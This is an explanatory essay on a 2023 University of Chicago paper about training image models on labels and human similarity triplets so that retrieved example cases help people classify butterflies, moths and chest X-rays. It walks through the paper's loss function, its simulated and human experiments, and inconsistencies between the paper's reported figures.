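# Chenhao Tan and colleagues on learning human-compatible representations for case-based decision support

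## Why retrieved examples can mislead people, and how the paper trains against it

Case-based decision support helps a person judge a new case by showing labelled past cases that resemble it. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support* (2023), Han Liu, Yizhou Tian, Chacha Chen, Shi Feng, Yuxin Chen and Chenhao Tan, computer scientists at the University of Chicago, trained an image model on both the pictures' correct labels and people's judgments of which pictures look alike. Laypeople shown examples retrieved by this model classified chest X-rays as normal or pneumonia with 79.1% accuracy, compared with 63.8% for those shown examples from a model trained on labels alone.

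Radiologists compare a new scan with earlier ones, and judges refer to similar cases when they pass sentence, as Liu (2024) points out in *Empowering Humans with Machines*, a doctoral dissertation that reprints the paper as a chapter. In fields like these, a person usually makes the final decision, for ethical and legal reasons, and the model is used to inform that person. A model that is very accurate on its own may be bad at this, because it may solve the problem in a way that people cannot follow. Liu and colleagues give the example of move 37, a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo.

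Tan, the paper's senior author, supervised the doctorate of its first author, Liu, and the paper fits Tan's broader argument about explanations of AI predictions. Tan's 2022 talk slides, *Towards Human-Centered Explanations of AI Predictions*, distinguish emulation tasks from discovery tasks. In an emulation task, such as deciding whether a customer review is angry or pleased, the machine copies judgments people already know how to make. In a discovery task, such as telling a fake hotel review from a real one, people may not know the answer. Many high-stakes decisions are discovery tasks, and Tan summarizes the evidence on them as "Human+AI rarely outperforms AI". In a study of fake reviews by Vivian Lai and Tan, people working alone were right 51.1% of the time. With the model's label and a statement of its accuracy, they were right 74.6% of the time, compared with 87% for the model alone.

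According to Tan's profile at UChicago's computer science department, current explanations fail to improve decisions because their designers have not modelled how people interpret them, and the remedy is to build algorithms that align explanations with human intuitions. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (2022) supports this view with a proof in a formal framework. Explanations can help people learn where a model draws the line between classes, but they cannot help people learn where the true line runs, or where the model errs, without some assumption about the intuitions people bring to the task. The 2023 paper measures one such intuition, visual similarity.

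### A nearest neighbour that looks nothing like the test image

An image model of this kind turns each picture into a representation, which is a list of numbers (50 or 512 of them in the paper). It measures how similar two pictures are by the distance between their lists. The past case retrieved for a new picture is its nearest neighbour, the training image whose list is closest to its own. Whether that image helps anyone depends on what kind of similarity the model learned in training.

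The paper's running example is telling butterflies from moths, using 200 photographs from ImageNet, a large public image collection, with two species in each class. A ResNet (a standard type of image network) trained only on the two labels classified 97.5% of test images correctly. Its representation separates the classes so well that a simple boundary divides them almost perfectly. Yet for the test photograph in the paper's opening illustration, the nearest neighbour in this representation looks unlike it. Another training image looks much more like it but is farther away in the representation. A second model, trained to reproduce people's similarity judgments, retrieved that image first.

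One illustration proves little, since Liu and colleagues presumably picked it to make the point, but there is a general reason to expect the problem. A label gives the network only an image's class. "Butterfly" covers both the peacock, with its bright eyespots, and the plain brown ringlet, so training on the label doesn't penalize the network for placing a peacock beside a ringlet, or for ignoring wing pattern wherever some other feature separates the classes. Liu and colleagues add that models trained on labels almost always exploit patterns that people find counterintuitive or cannot see. A representation trained only for classification (the paper calls it MLE, for maximum likelihood estimation) can therefore separate the classes very well but be a poor guide to which images look alike to people.

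Retrieved examples can mislead people because of how people use them. The paper assumes that people naturally look for the displayed image most like the new one and answer with its label. Suppose the new photograph shows a butterfly, but the nearest butterfly in the representation looks unlike it and the nearest moth happens to share its colours. A sensible person would answer "moth", even though the classifier may have had the right answer. This harm also appeared in the butterfly experiment, where people did worse with examples from the classification-only representation than with examples drawn at random.

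### Three ways of choosing what to show

Given a representation, somebody still has to decide which neighbours to display. Suppose the classifier labels a new photograph "moth".

In justification, the person sees the prediction and the nearest training image of the predicted class, here the nearest moth, which is shown as a reason for the prediction. Liu and colleagues compare two representations on this task head-to-head. They show people the test image with one image retrieved using each representation and ask which of the two looks more like the test image.

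Neutral decision support shows a person the nearest moth and the nearest butterfly, each with its label, and lets them decide without seeing the model's prediction. This avoids biasing them towards the model's answer and focuses their attention on the small region where the decision is hard. But if the new photograph lies very close to the boundary between moths and butterflies, all three pictures may look so alike that nobody can tell which two belong together. Two close neighbours also show only a narrow part of the data, which could give people a distorted idea of what moths in general look like.

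When a classifier predicts "moth", persuasive decision support shows the nearest moth and the farthest butterfly. Only the moth resembles the new photograph, so the person tends to choose "moth" even if the prediction isn't stated. This works very well when the classifier is right. When it is wrong, the person sees the closest example of the wrong class beside the least similar example of the right one, which is about the most misleading pair possible. Liu and colleagues say that the method would probably lead to over-reliance and may be unethical in practice. They use it only to test whether "near" and "far" in a representation match what people see. If they match, people should follow the predicted label easily. If people don't follow it, the distances probably mean little to them.

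### Why the predicting model must supply the examples

Liu and colleagues reject a seemingly easy fix for the odd-looking neighbour. The fix would keep the accurate classifier for predictions and train a second model on human similarity judgments to choose the pictures.

An example can justify a prediction to a person only if the person can see how it resembles the case being decided. A representation trained only for classification fails to ensure this, because it can place photographs close together for reasons the viewer can't see.

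The likeness must also be one that the predicting model uses. A justification should give a reason for *this* prediction, so it has to come from the representation that produced the prediction. The paper calls this "faithful". A representation trained only to reproduce human choices about similarity meets the visibility requirement but isn't faithful, because it played no part in the prediction.

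Examples retrieved by a second model can therefore persuade people without justifying the classifier's decision. For example, a classifier might call an X-ray "pneumonia" because of a marker that one hospital prints on its films. A second model then searches the pneumonia films and returns one with a similar chest. The viewer sees a convincing match and concludes that the classifier had good grounds, when it actually relied on the marker. This fault becomes harder to notice as the second model gets better at finding lookalikes. This is why the paper aims for a *single* representation that both separates the classes and places images that look alike to people close together.

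Faithfulness is the easier of the two requirements to dispute, since someone who cares only whether the patient gets the right diagnosis might not mind where the picture came from. Sharing a representation also ensures less than the word "faithful" suggests. The distance used to pick the neighbour counts every number in the list equally, whereas the classifier's final layers can rely heavily on some numbers and ignore others. A network could in principle store class information in one part of the list and visual likeness in another, and nothing in the training objective prevents this. Its neighbours and predictions would both look right, but the likeness would have little to do with the predictions. A single representation still provides a weaker but useful link, because two images with nearly identical lists will normally get nearly identical predictions. There is no such link when the neighbours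 come from a separate model.

Neutral decision support shows no prediction, so it has nothing to justify and needs a slightly different argument. Liu and colleagues appeal to the person's agency. The nearest image from each class is meant to be honest evidence from the model's representation, which the person is free to weigh. For this to work, the neighbours must look similar to the new image and keep enough information about class to show how the model has learned to separate the classes.

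### Why human accuracy is not the target

Although decision support is meant to improve decisions, Liu and colleagues explicitly decline to choose examples by how accurate they make people, because that goal would reward manipulation. A system could deliberately show distant examples to push people towards a particular answer, as persuasive decision support does. When the classifier is right 97% of the time, pushing people towards its answer is a very effective way to raise their accuracy. People would then be repeating the model's answer while believing they had reached it themselves.

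Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, had used an approach that the Chicago group declined. They start with a neural network that turns inputs into a representation and then predicts from it, and they replace the predicting part with a person. Training then adjusts the representation so that the person decides well. This requires knowing how a small change in the representation would change the decision, which nobody can compute for a person. So they alternate between two steps. They show people the current representations, record their decisions, and fit a small network to imitate those decisions. Then they retrain the representation so that the network's imitated decisions are correct, and show the new representations to people again.

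Their simplest experiment closely resembles the butterfly problem. Each item was a cloud of 40 points in three dimensions that formed an X or an O when viewed from the right angle, and the system had to learn which flat scatterplot to show. A machine classifier could be fully accurate on a starting projection that people couldn't read. Twelve computer science students averaged 68% in the first test round and 91% in the fifth, without ever seeing a prediction or learning whether they had been right. The group was small, but three quarters of the students had reached 100% by the end.

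In a larger experiment on loan applications, with about 5,000 decisions from online workers, the representation was a computer-generated face whose expression conveyed the advice. Accuracy rose from 57.5% without advice to 69% after six rounds of training, close to the 70% accuracy of people who saw the model's numerical prediction. The faces conveyed more than a yes or no, since accuracy fell when the researchers shuffled them among applications with the same predicted answer. But they are an uncomfortable kind of evidence, because training selects expressions for their effect on people's decisions. Hilgard and colleagues acknowledge that their method shares the dangers of persuasive technology in general, and they call for scrutiny of any system optimised to promote particular decisions.

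Like Liu and colleagues, Hilgard and colleagues want to protect human agency, and they object that the usual approach of predicting and then explaining turns people into auditors of an expert machine. They also train towards the correct outcome rather than steering people to whatever a model predicts. The main difference is in how the two groups use human data. In the Chicago paper, people judge which images look alike and a fixed rule selects the nearest ones to show, so the training objective never refers to anyone's decision. Liu and colleagues did consider decisions later, when choosing which version of their representation to put before people. One of their criteria was how accurately a simulated person decided with its examples.

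### The training objective

The human data come as triplets. A person sees a reference image and two candidates, and chooses the one that looks more like the reference. This is easier than giving a numerical rating, since few people could say how similar two moths are on a scale of one to ten.

Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses, one for labels and one for triplets:

loss = λ × Σ [−log p(correct label)] + (1 − λ) × Σ max(d(reference, chosen) − d(reference, rejected) + 1, 0)

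The first sum runs over labelled images and is the ordinary cross-entropy loss for classifiers, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1, so confident mistakes produce a large loss.

The second sum runs over triplets. The function d is the Euclidean distance between two representations: subtract one list from the other number by number, square the differences, add them up and take the square root. The loss for a triplet reaches zero only when the rejected candidate lies at least one unit farther from the reference than the chosen candidate does. Take a chosen candidate at distance 2.0:

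| d(reference, chosen) | d(reference, rejected) | Calculation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 − 1.5 + 1 | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 − 2.4 + 1 | 0.6 |
| 2.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 − 3.2 + 1 = −0.2, raised to 0 | 0 |

If the chosen image is at distance 2 from the reference image and the rejected one is at 1.5, the model has the order wrong, and training pulls the chosen image closer and pushes the rejected one away. If the rejected image is at 2.4, the order is right, but the gap of 0.4 is smaller than the required margin of 1, so a smaller loss remains. At 3.2, the gap exceeds the margin and the triplet no longer affects training. Without the margin, a network could bring the loss to zero by giving every image the same list of numbers.

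The same distance can be used to test a representation. Triplet accuracy is the share of unseen human choices for which the candidate the person chose lies nearer to the reference than the other candidate. Random guessing would give 50%.

The weight λ sets the balance between the two losses. Setting λ to 1 removes the triplet loss and leaves an ordinary classifier, with the classification-only representation. Setting it to 0 removes the cross-entropy loss and gives the similarity-only representation (TML in the paper), which cannot predict a class. Liu and colleagues use λ = 0.5 for the version they call human-compatible, or HC, although the two losses may not have equal influence at that setting because they have different scales and are computed over different data. They also tried 0.2 and 0.8 and saw no clear trend in how well the examples supported decisions, so the exact setting seems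 to matter little.

The network starts from ResNet-18, an 18-layer network that has already learned general visual features from ImageNet. A small added layer turns its output into the representation, and a classifier uses that representation to make predictions. Both losses train the same representation, and the search for neighbours also uses it, so the design meets the requirement for a single representation. For the chest X-rays, the group started from a ResNet-18 they had further trained to classify X-rays, because it did better in simulated decisions.

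The two losses sometimes conflict. Suppose the reference is a dull brown butterfly and the candidates are a brightly patterned butterfly and a dull brown moth. Many people would reasonably choose the moth, since the question was about looks. The triplet loss then pulls the butterfly towards the moths, while the cross-entropy loss pushes it towards its own class. Filtering removes triplets from the training data if the person chose a candidate from another class over one from the reference's class. This removed 15.75% of the triplets for butterflies and moths and 20.69% for chest X-rays.

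Filtering made simulated decisions more accurate, but it conflicts slightly with the aim of learning how people see. The discarded triplets record cases in which appearance misleads people, and a person who looks at the brown butterfly will still think it looks like a moth, whatever the network has learned.

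## Experiments with a simulated decision maker

Before showing examples to people, Liu and colleagues tested the three representations on a simulated person, a formula that calculates how alike pictures look and uses the result to simulate a decision. Unlike with a real person, the researchers could set how well this sense of similarity suited the task, anywhere from useless to perfect, and see which representation helped.

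### The artificial insects

The task uses 2,000 computer-drawn insects of two fictional species, Weevil and Vespula. Singla, Bogunovic and colleagues drew an earlier version with two features for *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify* (2014), to study in a controlled way how to teach people new categories. For *Near-Optimal Machine Teaching via Explanatory Teaching Sets* (2018), Yuxin Chen, Mac Aodha and colleagues added two irrelevant features, tail length and texture, and a harder rule for telling the species apart. An insect is a Weevil if its head and body are both mid-sized, and a Vespula otherwise. The Chicago group used 60% of the images for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing.

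The simulated person measures how different two insects a and b look with a weighted distance over the four features:

d(a, b) = √( Σ wᵢ (aᵢ − bᵢ)² )

Each weight wᵢ sets how much the person cares about one feature, and a weight of zero means the person ignores it. The researchers used the formula to generate 40,000 triplets for each set of weights. They also used it to simulate the person's decisions, giving each new insect the label of whichever example was closer to it.

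### Task alignment

Liu and colleagues describe each set of weights by its task alignment. This is the share of insects that the person would classify correctly by searching the whole labelled collection, with no model choosing the examples, and copying the label of the most similar-looking case.

Suppose that every feature runs from 0 to 1 and that the collection holds only two labelled insects. The new insect is a Weevil.

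| Insect | Head | Body | Tail | Texture | Distance with weights (0, 0, 1, 1) | Distance with weights (1, 1, 1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New insect | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | | |
| Labelled Weevil | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Labelled Vespula | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.57 |

A person with weights (0, 0, 1, 1) sees only tail and texture. The Weevil is √(0.3² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.42 away and the Vespula only 0.10, so the person answers "Vespula" and is wrong. With equal weights, the differences in head and body size also count, so the Vespula is √(0.4² + 0.4² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.57 away and the person correctly answers "Weevil". Someone who noticed head size but ignored body size would still narrowly get this insect wrong, because the Vespula would be 0.41 away.

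Over the whole dataset, weights of (0, 0, 1, 1) give 50% alignment, no better than chance. Ignoring only one of the two informative features gives 80% or 83%, depending on which one. Giving that feature 1/256 of the weight of the others raises alignment to 92% or 92.5%, and equal weights give 100%.

### What the representations learned

Learning the person's sense of likeness cost almost nothing in classification. In the paper's appendix, the human-compatible representation classified 99.5% of the insects correctly, compared with 99.8% for the classification-only one. Its triplet accuracy was 97.2%, almost equal to the 97.3% of the similarity-only representation and far above the 67.3% of the classification-only one. (The main text gives slightly different figures, 100% for classification and 96.8% for triplets.)

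The simulated person also strongly preferred the human-compatible representation's examples to those from the classification-only representation. The person judged its nearest example of the predicted species to be the closer match in 91.7% of comparisons at 50% alignment and 80.8% at 100% alignment. Liu and colleagues explain that when similarity aligns with species, a model trained on labels incidentally learns some of that similarity. For the nearest example of the other species, the preference stayed between 91.6% and 97.0%.

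These margins overstate the method's benefit, because the same formula was used both to generate the training triplets, without errors, and to evaluate the examples. The results show that the network can learn a consistent measure of similarity from triplets, but real people are less consistent and differ from one another.

### Neutral decision support

In neutral decision support, the simulated person sees the nearest Weevil and the nearest Vespula but no prediction. The table gives the person's accuracy in percent, with 95% confidence intervals. The last column shows results from training without filtering.

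| Task alignment | Classification-only | Similarity-only | Human-compatible | Human-compatible, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.3 ± 5.6 | 56.8 ± 4.9 | 75.9 ± 8.0 | 60.3 ± 5.1 |
| 80% | 89.9 ± 2.5 | 77.5 ± 8.4 | 90.1 ± 1.6 | 80.1 ± 2.5 |
| 83% | 89.6 ± 4.4 | 80.7 ± 3.8 | 92.8 ± 9.9 | 84.8 ± 5.3 |
| 92% | 89.7 ± 4.5 | 86.8 ± 1.2 | 94.9 ± 3.4 | 88.0 ± 0.0 |
| 92.5% | 90.1 ± 2.5 | 87.7 ± 2.5 | 95.5 ± 2.7 | 88.0 ± 8.1 |
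| 100% | 92.9 ± 2.8 | 100 ± 0.0 | 100 ± 0.0 | 100 ± 0.0 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that the human-compatible representation gives the best support at every alignment level. The averages support this, except for a tie with the similarity-only representation at 100%, but at 50% and 80% alignment its lead over the classification-only representation is less than one percentage point. At 83% and 92% the lead grows to between three and five points, but the confidence intervals still overlap. They are separate only at 100% and, barely, at 92.5%. On this task, teaching a model how a person perceives similarity clearly helps only when that perception already suits the task well.

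The similarity-only column stays close to the task alignment, as the definitions imply. A representation that matched the person's distances perfectly would retrieve the Weevil and the Vespula that look most like the new insect to that person. The person would then pick the closer of the two, which is the same as searching the whole collection for the best match. Examples chosen only for similarity therefore leave the person about as accurate as they would be without a model.

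By the same reasoning, the better scores must come from which examples the model retrieves. At 50% alignment, the person looks only at tail and texture, which don't separate the species, yet is right about 76% of the time with human-compatible examples. When the closest lookalike in the collection belongs to the wrong species, the person can answer correctly only if the model doesn't show it. Training on labels probably keeps such lookalikes out of the display because it places borderline Vespulas nearest to a Weevil, whatever their tails look like.

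This makes it less clear that the support is "neutral". It chooses examples by the same rule for both species and doesn't show the person a prediction. But when the person's sense of similarity is a poor guide to the answer, the support works by leaving out the cases that would have misled them.

### The effect of filtering

Filtering matters more than the paper's main results suggest. Without it, the human-compatible representation did worse than the classification-only one at every alignment level below 100%. The gap was 15 points at 50% alignment and almost 10 at 80%, both well outside the confidence intervals. At the three levels from 83% to 92.5%, the gap was two to five points, and the intervals overlapped.

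The unfiltered scores resemble those of the similarity-only representation, as one would expect if the unfiltered triplets train the model to retrieve misleading lookalikes. Filtering removes the choices that pull those lookalikes closer. It also slightly worsened results in the head-to-head test, where the simulated person preferred the nearest example of the other species less often after filtering at five of the six alignment levels. The simulated person makes no random errors, so the discarded triplets contain no noise, although Liu and colleagues describe filtering as removing "human noise" while losing some similarity judgment.

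### Are the triplets just extra labels?

Filtering uses the class labels to decide which triplets to keep, so the triplets might help only because they carry more information about species, and the person's perception might add nothing. Liu and colleagues tested this at 92% alignment with two controls, generating 40,000 new triplets for each condition.

In the first control, Tan and colleagues made triplets from the labels alone. The "chosen" candidate always belonged to the same species as the reference and the "rejected" one to the other species, so the data contained no judgments of similarity. In the second, they used the simulated person's actual choices, but only between two candidates of the same species, so the choices gave no information about which species was which.

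| Triplets used in training | Head-to-head preference over classification-only (predicted species) | Neutral accuracy | Persuasive accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (classification-only) | | 89.7% | 90.3% |
| Made from labels | 50.9% | 72.3% | 80.3% |
| Person's choices within one species | 89.0% | 96.0% | 99.8% |
| Person's choices, filtered | 88.9% | 94.9% | 100% |

Training with triplets made from labels did much worse than training with no triplets at all, which Liu and colleagues suggest may be due to overfitting. Another possible cause is that these triplets only train the network to place every Weevil closer to other Weevils than to any Vespula. They don't train it to keep similar-looking Weevils together, and they may weaken whatever similarity the classifier had learned to represent.

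The within-species triplets did as well as the filtered set, although they contain no information about species. This result is the paper's best evidence that perception itself drives the improvement. It also suggests a simpler way to collect data, since a researcher who asks only for comparisons between candidates of one class has no inconsistent triplets to discard. Liu and colleagues report the controls at only one alignment level, where the person's perception already fits the task quite well, so they don't show whether the same holds at 50% or 80%.

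### Persuasive decision support

In persuasive decision support, the simulated person was right 100% of the time with human-compatible examples at every alignment level, including when the person ignored both head and body size. With examples from the classification-only representation, accuracy was 70.4% at 50% alignment and between 90.0% and 91.9% at the other levels, much the same as in neutral support. Replacing the nearest example of the other species with the farthest one therefore barely changed the person's answers. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that distances between species in that representation don't match what the person sees.

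A perfect score here measures how easily the examples sway the simulated decision maker. One that sees none of the relevant features follows the predicted label as reliably as one that sees them all. The classifier is almost never wrong about these insects, so the simulation can't show how much damage persuasive examples would do when the prediction is wrong.

The similarity-only scores on this test are harder to interpret because that representation doesn't predict a species, so the examples have no prediction to support. The scores ranged from 86.3% to 90.6% at lower levels of alignment and reached 100% at full alignment.

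### Other settings

Changing λ made little difference. At 92% alignment, neutral accuracy was 93.5%, 94.9% and 96.0% for λ values of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. At 92.5% alignment, it was 94.5%, 95.5% and 92.3%, so accuracy did not rise consistently with λ. Some of the averages have very wide confidence intervals, such as ±54 points for λ = 0.2 at 50% alignment, which suggests that each average comes from only a few training runs.

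The number of triplets mattered more. In his dissertation's version of the experiment, Liu plots the results as the group repeatedly halved the training set from 20,000 triplets to 312. The simulated person's head-to-head preference for the human-compatible examples weakened, and neutral accuracy fell towards that of the classification-only representation, apart from one outlier at the smallest size. Persuasive accuracy stayed at 100% throughout. Evidently, a rough sense of similarity is enough to tell a very similar insect from a very different one, but choosing between two close neighbours takes much more data.

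The group repeated the experiment with a simpler rule, in which a straight line separates the species by head and body size. The human-compatible representation averaged higher in neutral support at all four alignment levels tested, for example 91.1% against 79.2% at 84% alignment. This was more favourable than the result with the original rule, but the intervals were again wide and overlapped at every level except the highest, 98.5% alignment.

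### What the simulated person leaves out

The simulation lets the researchers study one cause at a time. They can change a person's sense of similarity while keeping the pictures, labels and decision rule fixed, or remove one kind of triplet and see how that affects the results. But the simulation assumes that everyone has the same fixed sense of similarity and always copies the label of the closer example. A real participant may guess, get tired, or work out after a few dozen insects that the tail doesn't matter.

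In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Valerie Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) propose a different kind of simulation for screening explanations before a study with people. They train a model on labelled practice cases, using the information that a participant would see, and measure how often it reaches the right answer. Because the model learns how to use that information, its score shows whether the explanation contains something useful. The simulated person in the insect task never learns, so its score shows how well someone could do by applying one simple habit to the examples.

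Both approaches leave out cognitive biases. Valerie Chen and colleagues found that significant gaps between explanations in their simulations matched similar gaps among people, across three uses of explanations. They warn against treating a simulated score as a forecast of human accuracy and against relying on small differences. By that standard, the human-compatible representation's lead at 50% and 80% alignment is too small to rely on, but leaving out filtering at those levels does enough harm to take seriously.

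Yuxin Chen and colleagues taught these two insect species to online workers, about 30 for each teaching method. Their method improved real learners less than simulated ones. The workers found small differences in size hard to notice, and size is the only thing that separates a Weevil from a Vespula. The simulated person detects even the slightest difference in any feature it gives weight to, so real people shown the same examples would probably make more mistakes.

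## Experiments with people on butterflies, moths and chest X-rays

Liu and colleagues next showed examples to people hired through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. With both butterflies and chest X-rays, people classified images far more accurately using human-compatible examples than using classification-only ones. Yet when asked which examples looked more like the test image, people had almost no preference. Liu and colleagues don't explain how both results can be true.

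The group ran the butterfly studies in April and May 2022 and the X-ray studies that September. An earlier workshop paper, *Towards Effective Case-Based Decision Support with Human-Compatible Representations*, reported that people predicted more accurately with the new examples.

### Collecting the similarity judgments

The butterfly task uses 200 photographs of peacock butterflies, ringlet butterflies, caterpillar moths and tiger moths. The X-ray task uses 3,166 images, half of them normal and half showing pneumonia. The group set aside a fifth of each collection for testing, or 40 photographs and about 633 X-rays.

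The group told the workers who supplied the triplets that there was no right or wrong answer. Eighty workers answered 50 questions each about butterflies and moths, giving 4,000 triplets. A hundred workers answered 20 questions each about X-rays, giving 2,000. The group asked fewer questions about X-rays because a pilot study suggested that comparing them takes more mental effort. The judgments cost only about $76 for the butterflies and $80 for the X-rays. The butterfly survey took a median of only 3 minutes 22 seconds, or roughly four seconds per question.

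Filtering removed 15.75% of the butterfly triplets and 20.69% of the X-ray triplets, which gives a rough idea of how often appearance misled people. It can remove a triplet only if the candidates come from different classes, which was true of about half the triplets if the group drew candidates at random. On that assumption, people chose the candidate from the wrong class in about 32% of such comparisons for butterflies and 41% for X-rays. Guessing would give 50%, so a layperson's judgment of whether two X-rays look alike is a poor guide to whether both show pneumonia.

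In the butterfly experiments, people saw examples from a filtered human-compatible representation, which had a triplet accuracy of 70.7%, compared with 63.1% for the classification-only one. Without filtering, the human-compatible representation reached 76.2%. The group also tried LPIPS, a ready-made measure of how similar images look to people, but it reached 55.0% at best, so a general-purpose measure evidently could not replace asking people about the pictures of these insects.

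### The decision task

For the butterfly and moth experiment, the group recruited 161 people, excluded three who failed attention checks, and used the first 30 responses in each of five conditions. Each person classified all 40 test photographs in random order, without seeing the model's prediction. Each photograph appeared beside one labelled butterfly and one labelled moth. In the baseline condition, both examples were random members of their class. The other four conditions used neutral or persuasive support from each of the two representations.

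The group recruited 296 people for the X-ray decisions and excluded 44, most of them for failing a question about the instructions. That left 252, or about 50 per condition if the groups were equal. The participants had no medical training, so they first saw a short introduction showing where the lungs and heart are. The median time was 3 minutes 40 seconds, so each person could have judged only a small part of the X-ray test set.

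Screenshots in Liu's dissertation show that the instructions told participants to classify the test image "by determining which reference image looks the most similar". The paper assumes that people naturally decide this way, but the experiment can't test that assumption because participants had to follow the instructions. It mainly measures how often the example from the correct class looked more similar to the test image than the other example did.

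| Examples shown | Butterflies and moths: accuracy | Chest X-rays: accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random, one from each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Classification-only, neutral | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Classification-only, persuasive | 79.5% | 77.0% |
| Human-compatible, neutral | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Human-compatible, persuasive | 97.8% | 90.0% |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 17.8% for butterflies and 13.2% for pneumonia. These are the percentage-point gains of neutral support with human-compatible examples over neutral support with random examples. The gains over classification-only examples are 34.8 and 15.3 points.

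For butterflies, about half of the larger gain arises because people scored 17 points lower with classification-only examples than with random ones, a highly significant difference. For X-rays, people did about as well with classification-only examples as with random ones (p = 0.39), so the choice of baseline matters much less.

### Small differences in similarity, large differences in decisions

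In the butterfly comparison, 30 workers chose between the two representations' nearest examples of the predicted class for each test photograph. They preferred the human-compatible example 53.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of ±3.0 points (p = 0.041). For X-rays, 50 workers made 20 comparisons each and preferred the human-compatible example 51.6% of the time, which is not significantly different from chance. Liu and colleagues attribute the weaker X-ray result to the difficulty laypeople have telling apart two X-rays of the same class.

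That preference seems too small to explain a 35-point rise in accuracy. One likely factor in the butterfly task is that each class contains two species that look quite different. *Near-Optimally Teaching the Crowd to Classify*, which introduced the task, describes peacock butterflies and caterpillar moths as easy to tell apart, and ringlet butterflies and tiger moths as hard. A network trained only on class labels might retrieve a ringlet for a photograph of a peacock, leaving the viewer without a good match.

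The score for random examples fits this idea. A random butterfly belongs to the same species as the test butterfly about half the time. Someone who was always right in those cases and guessed in the rest would score 75%, close to the observed 77.5%.

If the human-compatible example always showed the right species and the classification-only one did so half of the time, people should have preferred the human-compatible example in about 75% of head-to-head comparisons. They preferred it in only 53%, which would mean that the classification-only representation retrieved the wrong species only about 6% of the time.

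The example from the other class, which was part of the decision task but not the head-to-head comparison, might explain more. If the classification-only representation often retrieved a moth that looked like the test butterfly, people would make mistakes even with a good butterfly beside it, and their accuracy could fall below the score for random examples. But in persuasive support, which shows the farthest moth instead of the nearest, people scored only 79.5% with classification-only examples, hardly better than with random ones. This suggests that the butterflies weren't good matches either.

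People may also have compared the pictures differently in the two tasks. In the head-to-head task, they read that there was no right answer, so they might have judged similarity by pose, colour or background. In the decision task, the labels and the stated goal could have drawn their attention to wings and bodies. They also saw up to 40 labelled pairs in a row and could have learned which species were moths. If so, human-compatible examples may help because they share the features that distinguish the classes, even when they don't look more alike overall.

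All of these explanations are inferences from the published averages. Accuracy for each species would help to decide between them. So would a head-to-head comparison of the examples from the other class, which the group ran for the insects with the simulated person but not with real people.

### What the simulated agent predicted

Liu and colleagues had also tested the photographs and X-rays on a simulated agent, a similarity-only network that chose whichever example was closer to the test image in its own representation. It was an imperfect stand-in for people, since it correctly predicted only 75.9% of unseen human choices about butterflies and moths.

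The table compares its accuracy with people's. The X-ray simulation figures are for the filtered human-compatible representation with 512 numbers per image, which did best in simulated neutral support.

| Task and support | Classification-only: agent | Classification-only: people | Human-compatible: agent | Human-compatible: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies, neutral | 87.5% | 60.5% | 87.5% | 95.3% |
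| Butterflies, persuasive | 87.5% | 79.5% | 100% | 97.8% |
| X-rays, neutral | 72.6% | 63.8% | 80.4% | 79.1% |
| X-rays, persuasive | 88.2% | 77.0% | 94.6% | 90.0% |

With human-compatible examples, the agent's accuracy was always within eight points of people's. With classification-only examples, it was always higher than people's, by 8 to 27 points. The agent and the classifier were built on the same kind of pretrained network, so the agent may have detected similarities in the classifier's examples that people can't see.

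For neutral support on butterflies, the agent predicted no gain. It chose the human-compatible representation's examples in 70% of comparisons for the predicted class and 97.5% for the other class. Closer matches make a decision easier when they come from the right class and harder when they come from the wrong one, so the two effects may have cancelled out. People did much better, which suggests that the wrong-class examples misled them less than they misled the agent.

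The simulation did better on X-rays, where it predicted a gain of about 8 points and people gained 15. It correctly predicted that human-compatible examples would do at least as well in all four comparisons, but it predicted the size of the advantage poorly.

### Conflicting figures for the X-rays

It is unclear how well the X-ray representations matched people's sense of similarity, because the text and table in the paper's appendix give different triplet accuracies. The text gives 69.1% for the similarity-only representation and 72.2% for the unfiltered human-compatible one, while the table gives 61.8% and 60.2%. In the table, filtering lowers the human-compatible figure to 56.1%, below the 58.8% for the classification-only representation.

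Liu reprints both sets of figures in his dissertation without correcting them. Neither the paper nor the dissertation specifies which X-ray version people saw. The most likely one is the filtered version with 512 numbers, since it gave the best simulated decisions and the group used those simulations to choose a version.

If that is right and the table is correct, people became 15 points more accurate with examples from a representation that predicted their similarity judgments no better than the baseline. The test set probably contained about 400 triplets, so the shortfall of 2.7 points is within the margin of error, but the table would still be no evidence that the representation captured how people see X-rays. The gain might come from another effect of the extra training, such as a change in which borderline cases the model places nearby. The insect experiment included controls that separate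 human perception from other effects of training on triplets, but the group reports no such controls with people.

There is also a smaller discrepancy about filtering. According to the appendix text, filtering improved the simulated agent's head-to-head preference on X-rays, but in the table, the preference for the human-compatible example of the predicted class falls from 67.5% to 59.9% with 512 numbers, and the other three comparisons fall too.

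### Comparisons the experiments left out

No group classified the images without examples, so the experiments don't show how much examples help. Random examples are a questionable substitute for having none, because the instructions tell people to choose the more similar example. Someone who already recognises a peacock butterfly could be misled by a ringlet and a tiger moth. This is probably less of a problem for the X-rays, since most laypeople can't recognise pneumonia.

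No group saw the model's prediction either. Liu and colleagues explain that they hid it so that people would focus on the similarity between examples. But the baseline classifiers correctly classified 97.5% of the photographs and 97.3% of the X-rays. A person who copied their predictions would have been about 2 percentage points more accurate than people with neutral support on butterflies, and 18 points more accurate on X-rays.

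The group answers that human accuracy isn't the only goal, because neutral support preserves people's agency. That answer would be more convincing if people using the examples could catch the model's mistakes. The butterfly experiment can hardly test this, because the model made only one mistake on 40 photographs (97.5% accuracy). The X-ray classifier made more mistakes, but the paper doesn't report how people did on the images it got wrong.

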